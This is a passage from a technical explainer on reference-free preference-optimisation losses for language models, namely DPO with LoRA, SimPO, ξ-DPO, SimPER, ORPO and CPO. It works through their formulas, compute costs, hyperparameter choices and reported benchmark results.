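Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of additional ones, called an adapter. In each layer it modifies, it replaces the weight matrix W with W + sBA, where A and B are narrow trainable matrices and s is a constant. Switching off the adapter removes sBA and leaves the original model, which can serve as the reference. The trainer runs each pair through the same model twice, once with the adapter and once without. According to *peft integration*, a guide to using adapters with Hugging Face's library, the DPO trainer does this automatically.

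Without this trick, the reference would need a lot of extra memory. Suppose the adapter has 1% as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model. At 16 bytes each, its 70 million parameters need 1.1 GB, and the frozen weights need 14 GB. A separate reference would add another 14 GB and nearly double the total.

Switching off the adapter doesn't save computation, because the reference pass still runs at every step. That pass is a larger share of the total than in full training, because the backward pass doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. The backward pass therefore takes about as much work as one forward pass instead of two, and the reference pass makes up about a third of the computation. Caching the reference log-probabilities can reduce this share when training lasts several epochs.

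The method recovers whatever model the adapter was attached to, which may not be the SFT model. If SFT also used an adapter, the developer has to merge that adapter into the weights before DPO or keep a frozen copy of it. Otherwise the reference will be the model before SFT. A learning rate tuned for full training is also unlikely to suit an adapter. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* recommends 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO with LoRA, ten times its recommendation for full training.

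### Where the savings fail

Caching requires the responses to exist before training. In online DPO and reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses during training, and the reference has to score each of them. *Tulu 3* lists the reference among the three models in its reinforcement learning setup. An adapter still works in these cases, because the original weights are always in memory.

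The reference model also accounts for a smaller share of the total compute when training includes generation. In *Tulu 3*, reinforcement learning with a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, although part of the difference came from training an additional model to predict rewards.

A moving reference, as in TR-DPO, makes cached values out of date. Hugging Face doesn't allow reference updates together with caching, or with adapters that have no separate reference model. With hard updates, the policy and the reference are identical immediately after each update, so the trainer could use the policy at that point to score all the pairs it will need before the next update. This would save memory but not computation, and it would not help with soft updates, which change the reference after every step.

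Some losses need more than one reference value per response. Wu, Chen and colleagues list many methods that weight or select individual tokens. Caching remains practical if such a method needs only the reference's log-probability for each response token. With an average of 300 tokens per response, UltraFeedback has about 37 million response tokens, which take 147 MB at 4 bytes each.

The file becomes far larger if the loss uses the reference's scores for the entire vocabulary. With about 151,000 possible tokens and 2 bytes per score, the file for the same dataset would take 11 terabytes. ε-DPO uses all of these scores in its check on β, so it would lose most of the benefit of caching.

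Hugging Face's trainer can't use cached values with a streamed dataset or with Liger Kernel, a set of optimised GPU routines. Hugging Face says Liger Kernel cuts memory use by 60%. If that holds for a particular model, Liger Kernel would save more memory than removing the reference.

### The cost of finding good settings

A method that needs less compute per training run can still need more compute to tune. SimPO has a target margin γ as well as β, so its grid usually contains more combinations than DPO's. Ahrabian and colleagues tried five values of β for DPO and 24 combinations for SimPO (four values of β and six of γ). They trained each combination for one epoch and for three epochs, at several learning rates.

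Suppose one pass over the data costs four units for DPO and three for SimPO. Training for one epoch and then, in a separate run, for three epochs takes four passes. At a single learning rate, the searches cost

- DPO: 5 settings × 4 passes × 4 units = 80 units
- SimPO: 24 settings × 4 passes × 3 units = 288 units

A SimPO run takes 25% less compute than a DPO run of the same length, but the full SimPO search takes 3.6 times as much. If DPO uses cached log-probabilities, its search takes 5 × 4 × 3 + 1 = 61 units of compute, and the ratio rises to 4.7. Adding more learning rates multiplies the compute for both searches and barely changes the ratio. Ahrabian and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU hours, or two weeks on their entire cluster of 256 GPUs.

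The ratio depends on how researchers design the search. Meng and colleagues tried three values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, each at four learning rates. *AlphaDPO* (2024) lists three settings for DPO and 24 for SimPO, before learning rates. Pan and colleagues, whose search had two stages, started with seven settings for DPO and 12 for SimPO, then added eight learning-rate runs for each method. The table assumes one epoch per run, except for Ahrabian and colleagues:

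| Search | DPO runs | SimPO runs | Cost of DPO | Cost of DPO, cached | Cost of SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues, per learning rate | 10 | 48 | 80 | 61 | 288 |
| Meng and colleagues | 12 | 48 | 48 | 37 | 144 |
| *AlphaDPO*, per learning rate | 3 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 72 |
| Pan and colleagues | 15 | 20 | 60 | 46 | 60 |

With the two-stage search, SimPO and ordinary DPO use exactly the same amount of compute. A SimPO search uses less compute than an ordinary DPO search only if it needs fewer than 4/3 as many runs. If DPO reuses cached values, SimPO must need about the same number of runs or fewer to avoid using more compute than DPO.

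Removing the reference doesn't always add settings to search. *SimPER* (2025) searched only four learning rates. At three units per run, that search takes 12 units, a quarter as many as Meng and colleagues' DPO search.

A developer may need less than these totals, which reflect how much researchers chose to run. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO generally works well with β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, so a developer could start there and try only a few combinations. Ahrabian and colleagues found that SimPO's average result across the grid was better than DPO's, which makes a small search less risky.

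## How does SimPO work without a reference model?

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) scores a response by the policy's mean log-probability per token. It then subtracts the same number from every pair's score difference, in place of DPO's reference gap, which varies from pair to pair. The loss needs only the policy, so SimPO saves some memory and time.

### The reward and the loss

Meng and colleagues define the reward of a response with |y| tokens as

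r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x)

The loss asks the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a target margin γ:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ )

The two settings are easier to understand after a small rearrangement. Let g be the per-token gap, meaning the mean log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Then

loss = −log σ( β · (g − γ/β) )

The ratio γ/β is the target per-token gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and β determines how sharply the loss changes around that target. Length-normalised DPO has the same form, with the reference model's per-token gap in place of γ/β.

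In the example pair, the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 over 20 tokens, or −2.0 per token. The rejected response has −42 over 30 tokens, or −1.4 per token. The per-token gap is therefore −0.6. At β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO demands a gap of 0.5, so the pair falls short by 1.1 and the loss is −log σ(−2.2), or about 2.31. The three losses treat this pair very differently:

| Loss | Gap | Subtracted | Result | Weight of the pair in the update |
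|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 2 (total) | 0.5 (reference) | +1.5 | 0.46 |
| LN-DPO, β = 5 | −0.6 (per token) | −0.67 (reference) | +0.07 | 0.42 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | −0.6 (per token) | 0.5 (γ/β) | −1.1 | 0.90 |

Both versions of DPO treat the pair as correctly ordered because the policy has improved on the reference. SimPO gives the pair about twice as much weight as they do, because the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token than the chosen one.

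### Why use the mean?

Meng and colleagues give two reasons for using the mean log-probability. The first is that it matches the quantity that guides generation, while DPO's reward does not. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ordered correctly by DPO's reward, the chosen response had a lower mean log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO removes this mismatch because its reward is the mean log-probability multiplied by a constant.

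This argument is weaker than it sounds. Some forms of beam search, which builds several candidate responses at once, do rank them by mean log-probability. But Meng and colleagues generated their AlpacaEval 2 responses by random sampling and their Arena-Hard responses by taking the most probable token at each step, and neither procedure looks for the response with the highest mean. Under plain sampling, a response's total log-probability determines how often the policy produces it. The policy in the example already gives the chosen response a higher total, and would produce it about seven times as often as the rejected one. SimPO ranks the rejected response higher because that response spreads a similar total over 50% more tokens.

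The second reason, length, is more convincing. Suppose two responses both have an average log-probability of −2 per token, but one has 20 tokens and the other 30. Their totals are −40 and −60. If the longer one is the chosen response, a loss built on totals starts with a deficit of 20 unrelated to quality, and training has to inflate the probability of long responses to make it up. A loss built on means starts with no deficit. DPO is partly protected because the reference model's totals contain a similar deficit and subtracting them removes much of it, but a method without a reference needs some other correction.

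SimPO's normalisation also divides each response's gradient by its length, so a token in the 20-token response has 1.5 times the weight of one in the 30-token response. DPO weights every token equally, and long responses contribute more to the update.

Dividing by length weakens the link between length and reward but doesn't remove it. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and mean log-probability was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO trained without length normalisation. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's responses were still 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of four comparisons, and 3% shorter in the fourth.

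### What the target margin does

Without the margin γ, the weight of a pair falls below one half as soon as the chosen response has the higher mean log-probability. Meng and colleagues borrowed the margin from classification, where requiring a clear separation between two classes often improves a classifier's performance on new data.

A pair continues to affect training after its gap g reaches the target of γ/β. At that point, the loss is still 0.693 and the pair has a weight of one half. Increasing γ shifts the whole curve, so a pair keeps its influence until its gap is larger.

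A larger γ made the policy rank more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. The mean log-probability of the chosen responses also declined as γ grew, partly because log-probabilities can't exceed zero but have no lower limit, which leaves more room to widen the gap by lowering the rejected response. If both responses start at −1.0 per token, for example, a gap of 0.8 requires the chosen one to rise to −0.2, close to certainty, or the rejected one to fall to −1.8, or a mixture of both. Where the two share wording, lowering the rejected response tends to lower the chosen one too.

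### The 2024 results

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on four models, after searching over settings for both. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
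| Llama-3-8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in every comparison, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The standard deviation of each AlpacaEval 2 score is a little over one point, so most of these leads are larger than chance would produce. Gemma-2-9B scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after training with SimPO, up from 51.1%. In September 2024 this version ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, which scores models by human votes. Other groups have not always reproduced the lead over DPO.

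Better preference labels narrowed the difference between SimPO and DPO. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B Instruct again, using a stronger scoring model to pick the best and worst responses. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO then had a length-controlled win rate of 53.7% and DPO 48.2%, but both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO's responses were 11% shorter, so its whole lead came from the correction for length.

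### Which part of SimPO does the work?

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's two components one at a time, and also added each of them to DPO. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
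| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO does worse than DPO on both models and tends to produce long, repetitive text. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency when they removed the reference without replacing it. Part of the drop could also come from the scale of β, which changes when the normalisation is removed. A β of 2 applied to the total log-probability of a 200-token response is as steep as a β of 400 applied to the mean. However, Liu and colleagues' own loss also used totals and did best at β = 100, so a steep loss isn't necessarily bad.

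The target margin γ adds 4.7 points for the base model but only 1.2 for the Instruct model, which is within the noise. The tuned γ for the Instruct model was just 0.3, so setting it to zero changed little.

The last two rows help to separate the effect of normalisation from the effect of dropping the reference. On the base model, DPO with length normalisation scores 21.0%, almost as much as SimPO, so removing the reference seems to have contributed almost nothing. On the Instruct model, normalisation lowers DPO's score by five points, leaving it more than ten points behind SimPO. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Chosen and rejected responses differ a lot in length in the original UltraFeedback pairs, but have similar lengths in the pairs they generated for the Instruct model. That explains why normalisation wouldn't help there, but not why it would lower the score.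 They don't say whether they searched for a new β for the normalised DPO, which needs values many times higher than ordinary DPO.

They argue that γ doesn't help DPO because DPO already has a margin for each pair, equal to β times the reference gap. Measurements of that gap suggest that γ is not simply an average of these margins. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, measured the per-token gaps, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, of three starting models on four sets of training pairs. The median was 0.00 in all four cases, because the starting model favours the rejected response about as often as the chosen one. A typical reference gap would thus correspond to a γ of zero, while every tuned γ is positive. SimPO also uses the same γ for every pair, including those where the starting model strongly favours the rejected response.

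An SFT term directly raises the probability of the chosen response. On chat, adding one lowered the length-controlled win rate of the Llama-3 model trained with better labels from 53.7% to 41.4%.

### Choosing β, γ and the learning rate

SimPO uses β values of about 2 to 10, which are larger than in ordinary DPO because β multiplies a mean over tokens rather than a sum, as in length-normalised DPO. For 200-token responses, these values correspond to 0.01 to 0.05 in ordinary DPO, where developers typically try 0.01 to 0.1.

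The β, γ and learning rate columns give the settings that Meng and colleagues chose. The last two columns, calculated from β and γ, give the required per-token gap and the gap at which a pair's weight has fallen to 0.1.

| Model | β | γ | Learning rate | γ/β | Gap at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 | 1.00 |
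| Llama-3-8B Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, better labels | 10 | 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.30 | 0.52 |

A per-token gap is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. At γ/β = 0.80, the typical token of the chosen response has to be 2.2 times as probable as that of the rejected one, while at 0.12 it needs to be only 1.13 times as probable. The last row has the largest γ, but its required gap is smaller than those in three of the other four rows, and a pair's influence on training fades soonest there as the gap grows. Comparing values of γ without β is therefore misleading.

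The advice on these settings has shifted. Two of Meng and colleagues' four models used a γ outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that they first recommended. SimPO's developers have since suggested that a β as high as 10 may work better, though PyTorch still describes 2.0 to 2.5 as typical in its version of the loss and uses 2.0 as the default. The developers also suggest choosing β first and then trying 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4 for γ/β. None of the ratios in the first four rows lies between 0.25 and 0.4. Either the best ratio depends on the model and data, or performance changes little near the best ratio. The small effect of γ on Mistral-7B Instruct suggests the second explanation holds for at least that model.

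The learning rate can matter more than either. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B Instruct on the better labels, its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 38.8% at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, 44.6% at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 53.7% at 10⁻⁶. The highest of these rates also damaged the model's other abilities. At 10⁻⁵, training can reduce a model to incoherent or repetitive text. By contrast, the learning rate hardly affected Gemma-2-9B, and Meng and colleagues do not know why.

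SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so the learning rate and the length of training have to limit how far it moves. In the SimPO paper's tests, raising β reduced the KL divergence from the starting model, but less than it did for DPO.

### ξ-DPO: one threshold instead of two settings

Fan and colleagues argue that β and γ are hard to set together because each changes the effect of the other. A γ of 1 requires a per-token gap of 0.5 at β = 2 but only 0.1 at β = 10. β also determines which pairs the policy keeps learning from. With γ at 0, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has a weight of 0.08 at β = 5 and less than 0.01 at β = 10. Raising β thus leaves well-separated pairs with almost no weight and gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The number of pairs in each group depends on the dataset, so a β that works well for one dataset may work poorly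 for another.

Searching over the ratio γ/β keeps the required gap the same when β changes, which solves the first of these problems but not the second.

To show that the best γ depends on the data, Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on pairs close in quality and on pairs far apart. Reducing γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on the close pairs, but only lowered it from 31.5% to 30.2% on the distant ones. However, they used β = 2 for the close pairs and β = 10 for the distant ones, so the target gap in average log-probability, γ/β, fell from 3 to 0.5 for the close pairs and from 0.6 to 0.1 for the distant ones. A gap of 3 requires the typical chosen token to be 20 times as probable as the typical rejected one, which could ruin a model on either kind of data. The experiment is good evidence that an extreme γ/β harms the model, but it can't separate the effect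 of the data from that of β.

ξ-DPO replaces both settings with a threshold ξ. With a_w and a_l as the mean log-probabilities of the two responses, it first computes a scaled gap:

m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

Any constant multiplying the rewards cancels, so β disappears, and m always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the square of ξ − m, except that once m exceeds ξ, a function called LeakyReLU shrinks the difference almost to nothing before squaring. Without this step, the loss would pull well-separated pairs back towards the threshold. When Fan and colleagues left it out, the win rate of one Llama-3 model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. For the example pair, m is −0.6/3.4, or about −0.18. With ξ = 0.35, the pair is 0.53 below the threshold and its loss is 0.28.

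Developers don't find ξ by trial training runs. They compute m for every training pair with the starting model and take a high percentile of the results. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile when a strong scoring model produced the labels and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. This gave values of ξ from 0.28 to 0.90. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were

| Model | SimPO | ξ-DPO | ξ | Percentile |
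|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 30.2 | 33.2 | 0.45 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 43.8 | 47.1 | 0.90 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, better labels | 55.6 | 57.5 | 0.35 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 72.4 | 75.4 | 0.28 | 95 |

The gains are between 1.9 and 3.3 points. On writing database queries, a task with checkable answers, ξ-DPO solved 69.0% of problems and SimPO solved 68.7%, even though SimPO kept its original settings.

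The percentile still has to be chosen, and a wrong choice hurts performance. With the better labels, using the 99.9th percentile instead of the 95th lowered Llama-3's win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the 24.0% it had before training, and the model began to repeat itself. On Mistral, using the 95th instead of the 99.9th lowered the win rate from 33.2% to 29.3%, slightly below SimPO's.

A developer also can't tell from the measured gaps which percentile to use. Fan and colleagues describe data from a strong scoring model as "low-gap" and data from a weak one as "high-gap", but the two Llama-3 datasets have almost the same 95th percentile, 0.35 for the low-gap dataset and 0.33 for the high-gap one. The developer therefore has to judge the quality of the labels before setting ξ from the data, or train once with each percentile. Two runs are still far fewer than a full search over β and γ would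 take. The learning rate also still has to be chosen, and Fan and colleagues used a different one for each of the three model families.

### SimPER: no settings in the loss

*SimPER* goes further and removes every setting from the objective. Its loss is

loss = −exp(a_w) + exp(a_l)

The exponential of a mean log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is also the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For the example pair, the two geometric means are 0.135 and 0.247, so the loss is 0.111.

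SimPO's gradient pushes a_w up and a_l down with equal force. *SimPER* argues that this reduces the probability of rejected responses too fast, which also reduces the probability of chosen responses because the two share many tokens. Under SimPER, the force on each response equals its geometric mean probability. As the rejected response's log-probability falls from −1.4 to −5 per token, the force on it drops from 0.247 to 0.007, so the loss needs no β or γ to weaken the push. In training runs on Mistral-7B, the probability of the chosen responses fell less under SimPER than under SimPO.

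A drawback of the same rule is that SimPER does little to raise the probability of a chosen response when that probability is low. In the example pair, it pushes the rejected response down almost twice as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. The loss is also a sum of one term for each response, so it doesn't depend on which rejected response is paired with which chosen one. SimPER learns to favour the chosen responses as a group over the rejected ones, without using the comparison within each pair.

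The evidence for SimPER's performance is mixed. *SimPER* reports gains of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 over earlier methods. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B Instruct with the method and measured 24.3%, close to the 24.5% that Jang and colleagues found but well below the 37.8% in Liao and colleagues' comparison. Fan and colleagues attribute their result to the lack of a margin. That can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO with no margin (γ = 0) scored 30.9% on the same model in Meng and colleagues' ablation. Fan and colleagues also reused a learning rate from their own experiments, whereas *SimPER* searched over four. With no settings in the loss, the learning rate is the only setting left to adjust for a new model, so getting it right may matter more.

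*SimPER* also presents SimPO as highly sensitive to γ, based on scores from MT-Bench, where a judge model rates responses to 80 questions from 1 to 10. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that small differences on it may be random. In the AlpacaEval 2 ablation, which is a better guide, γ mattered for one model and hardly at all for the other.

### Does label smoothing give SimPO a finite target?

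Like DPO's margin, SimPO's gap has no finite resting point when every label points the same way. Xu and colleagues proposed to create one with label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(δ) − ε · log σ(−δ), with δ = β · (g − μ)

Here μ is the required per-token gap, equal to γ/β. Xu and colleagues set β = 0.1, μ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05. The two terms balance when σ(δ) = 0.95, or δ = log 19 ≈ 2.94. They divide this by β and report a balance point of about 29, which omits μ. Adding μ gives 29.9.

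A gap of 29.9 would be unremarkable between total log-probabilities, but g is a difference between per-token means. At that gap, the typical token of the chosen response is about ten trillion times as probable as that of the rejected one. Even if the policy were certain of every chosen token, the rejected response would need an average log-probability of −29.9 per token, whereas a model picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 151,000 would average −11.9. The resting point therefore exists mathematically, but no useful language model will come near it.

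The measured margins support this. In a sweep over ε, the final margin was 832 at ε = 0.05, which Xu and colleagues describe as roughly 30 times the predicted value. They attribute the discrepancy to interactions between training pairs. More likely, the two numbers are on different scales, because the measured margin is the log-ratio of whole-response probabilities and the predicted value is per token. For two responses of 300 tokens each, a total of 832 is a per-token gap of 2.8, while the resting point corresponds to a total of about 9,000. On that reading, training stopped less than a tenth of the way to the resting point.

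Across the sweep, the margin fell as ε rose, from 1,605 at ε = 0.01 to 341 at ε = 0.2. But each value was run only once, and in a separate test of DPO with four random seeds, the margins after 1,000 steps ranged from 152 to 2,219. Accuracy stayed between 49% and 52% at every ε.

At these settings, smoothing should barely alter training. It reduces the weight on a pair's gradient from σ(−δ) to σ(−δ) − ε. The weight falls from 0.56 to 0.51 at a per-token gap of −2, and from 0.46 to 0.41 at a gap of 2. Every pair in this range therefore loses 9% to 11% of its weight, and AdamW cancels nearly all of a change this uniform.

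The smoothed loss nevertheless scored slightly higher than SimPO on IFEval, an instruction-following test scored by a program. Over five seeds, it averaged 66.8% against SimPO's 66.5% on one model, 61.4% against 60.9% on a second, and 76.5% against 73.9% on a third. Only the last difference is clearly larger than chance. Xu and colleagues ran their baselines at default settings, so SimPO probably had a β near 2, about 20 times the smoothed loss's 0.1. A β of 0.1 makes the loss almost a straight line over realistic gaps, so all pairs keep nearly equal weight. The lower β alone could account for the gain.

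Smoothing would have a real effect at SimPO's usual values of β. With β = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the resting point is a per-token gap of 1.97, which makes the typical chosen token about seven times as probable as the typical rejected one. With β = 10, γ = 3 and the same ε, the resting point is a gap of 0.59. Training can reach gaps this large, so comparing runs with and without smoothing at one of these settings would properly test the idea.

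## How does ORPO merge fine-tuning and preference training, and does the merger work?

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) trains a base model on preference pairs in a single run, with no earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage and no reference model. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus a penalty that grows as the rejected response becomes more likely relative to the chosen one. The penalty is a useful preference loss, but in the most direct test of the merger it worked much better after a separate SFT stage.

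### The loss

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne started from a weakness of SFT. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses also rose. SFT had taught the model to write dialogue, but nothing in the loss discouraged worse responses.

ORPO uses the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, p(y) = exp( (1/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x) ), and turns it into odds:

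odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

loss = −log p(y_w) − λ · log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

The setting λ determines how much the penalty counts. Odds of 3 correspond to p = 0.75, and odds of 1 to p = 0.5. Because p is a mean per token, a 20-token response with p = 0.75 has a total probability of only 0.3%. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of 3 to mean that the model is three times as likely to produce the response as not to, which would be true if p were the probability of the whole response.

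For the example pair, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability per token | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| p | 0.135 | 0.247 |
| Odds | 0.157 | 0.327 |

The odds ratio is 0.48 and its logarithm is −0.74, so the penalty is −log σ(−0.74), or about 1.13 before multiplying by λ. With an SFT term of 2.0 and λ = 0.1, the total loss is 2.11.

### What the gradient does

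The gradient of the penalty is the product of two factors. The first is a weight, 1/(1 + odds ratio), which is 0.68 for the example pair and would fall to 0.09 if the chosen response had ten times the odds of the rejected one. The second is the difference between the gradients of the two mean log-probabilities, with each gradient first divided by 1 − p. This division amplifies the gradient more when a response is probable, since 1/(1 − p) is 1.01 at p = 0.01 and 10 at p = 0.9. Hong and colleagues mistakenly write that it amplifies the gradient when a response is improbable.

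Multiplying the factors gives the force of the penalty on each mean log-probability. In the example, before scaling by λ, the penalty pushes the chosen response up with a force of 0.78 and the rejected one down with a force of 0.90. The SFT term always adds an upward force of 1 on the chosen response. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.08 up and 0.09 down, so training is mostly SFT. At λ = 1 they are 1.78 up and 0.90 down.

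Hong and colleagues saw a similar shift when they varied λ for Mistral-7B. At 0.1, the rejected responses did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely while the gap between them widened. The model trained at 1.0 did better than the one trained at 0.1 on role-play and the humanities, but worse on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information.

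### Why odds and not probabilities?

Hong and colleagues argue that a simpler penalty, using the ratio p(y_w)/p(y_l), would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that has not yet learned the task. For the same two probabilities, the log odds ratio is always further from zero than the log probability ratio, so the loss can fall by the same amount with a smaller change in the policy. In their ablation, the mean log-probability of rejected responses quickly dropped below −4 with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit.

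The size of this effect depends on how probable the responses are. Suppose training has to bring the log ratio to 1. If the chosen response has p = 0.5, the rejected one has to fall to 0.18 with the probability ratio but only to 0.27 with the odds ratio. If the chosen response has p = 0.1, the two targets are nearly the same, at 0.037 and 0.039.

For improbable responses, then, ORPO's penalty is close to SimPO's loss with β = 1 and γ = 0. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) show in *RainbowPO* that the penalty approximates a length-normalised loss without a reference, in which β equals 1/(1 − p(y_l)) and so varies from pair to pair. For p(y_l) between 0.1 and 0.5, this β lies between 1.1 and 2.

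### The original results

In 2024, Hong and colleagues trained three larger models with ORPO on UltraFeedback. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 without the correction for length, in per cent:

| Base model | ORPO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 6.35 | 0.78 (SFT, then DPO) |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.44 | 4.96 (Llama-2-Chat 7B), 7.70 (Llama-2-Chat 13B) |
| Mistral-7B | 11.33 | 10.99 (Zephyr) |
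| Mistral-7B, cleaned data | 12.20 | 10.99 (Zephyr) |

The standard errors are about one point, so the two Mistral models are roughly level with Zephyr, which went through SFT on a separate dataset and then DPO. They matched it with one dataset and one training stage, which was still a notable result.

The comparisons with DPO are weaker evidence, because Hong and colleagues kept β at 0.1 throughout and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times what Hugging Face recommends for full training. Their DPO version of Llama-2-7B produced output they could not evaluate. They take this as support for ORPO, but the learning rate may have been too high.

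ORPO was also tested on OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using a reward model to compare responses. It beat SFT in 69% to 84% of comparisons. Against DPO, it won 42% and 49% of comparisons on the two datasets with the smallest model, and 71% and 58% with the largest. In a separate test on Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, ORPO's responses to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's, while its responses to different prompts were more distinct.

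### CPO: an SFT term in place of the reference

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) also combines an SFT term with a preference loss, but it starts from a model that has already had SFT. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed it for machine translation. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] ) − log π_θ(y_w|x)

The first part is the DPO loss with the reference gap set to zero, the same loss that made Liu and colleagues' model write responses twice as long as DPO's. Xu and colleagues justify it by assuming an ideal reference model that exactly matches the distribution of chosen responses. They prove that, up to a constant, the DPO loss with this reference never exceeds the loss without one, so lowering the reference-free loss also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. No such model is available, but training doesn't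 require one because the final loss has no reference term.

The SFT term comes from a constraint that keeps KL(π_w ‖ π_θ) small, where π_w is the same ideal distribution. Only the log π_θ part of this divergence depends on the policy, so reducing the divergence is the same as raising the log-probability of the chosen responses. DPO's reference keeps the policy near its starting point, whereas CPO's SFT term moves it towards the chosen responses, so how well the term works should depend on how good those responses are.

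Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B, a translation model, on about 2,000 sentences for each of ten translation directions. Each sentence had three translations: one by a person, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself. Two scoring models picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. The table gives average scores from one of those scoring models, on test sentences:

| Training | From English | Into English |
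|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

Because a model that helps choose the training data may not judge the result reliably, Xu and colleagues also asked four bilingual speakers to rate English translations of 400 Chinese sentences. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. Removing either part of the loss lowered CPO's scores. Adding the SFT term to DPO improved it considerably, so some of CPO's lead over DPO probably comes from that term and not from dropping the reference. The DPO baseline also used only one β value, 0.1.

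CPO's gains depend on how developers build the preference pairs. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) tested CPO on pairs whose chosen translation always came from the same source (the base model, GPT-4 or a human translator). In these tests, CPO did not outperform SFT. When the human translation was always chosen, the model scored lower after CPO than before it on every metric, including the one used to build the pairs. CPO was more stable when all the candidate translations came from the base model.

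CPO has trailed DPO on chat. Meng and colleagues measured length-controlled win rates of 9.8% for CPO and 15.1% for DPO on Mistral-7B Base, and 23.8% and 26.8% on the Instruct version. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on Llama-3-8B Instruct, where CPO's responses were about 8% longer than DPO's. CPO has no length normalisation, which may be part of the reason.

### One stage or two?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the claim that ORPO needs no separate SFT stage. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, they separated the loss into its components and trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in every case. The separate SFT stage used the chosen responses from the same pairs, so the two-stage models got no extra data. For the merged loss, they searched over three learning rates, four values of λ, and one or two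 epochs.

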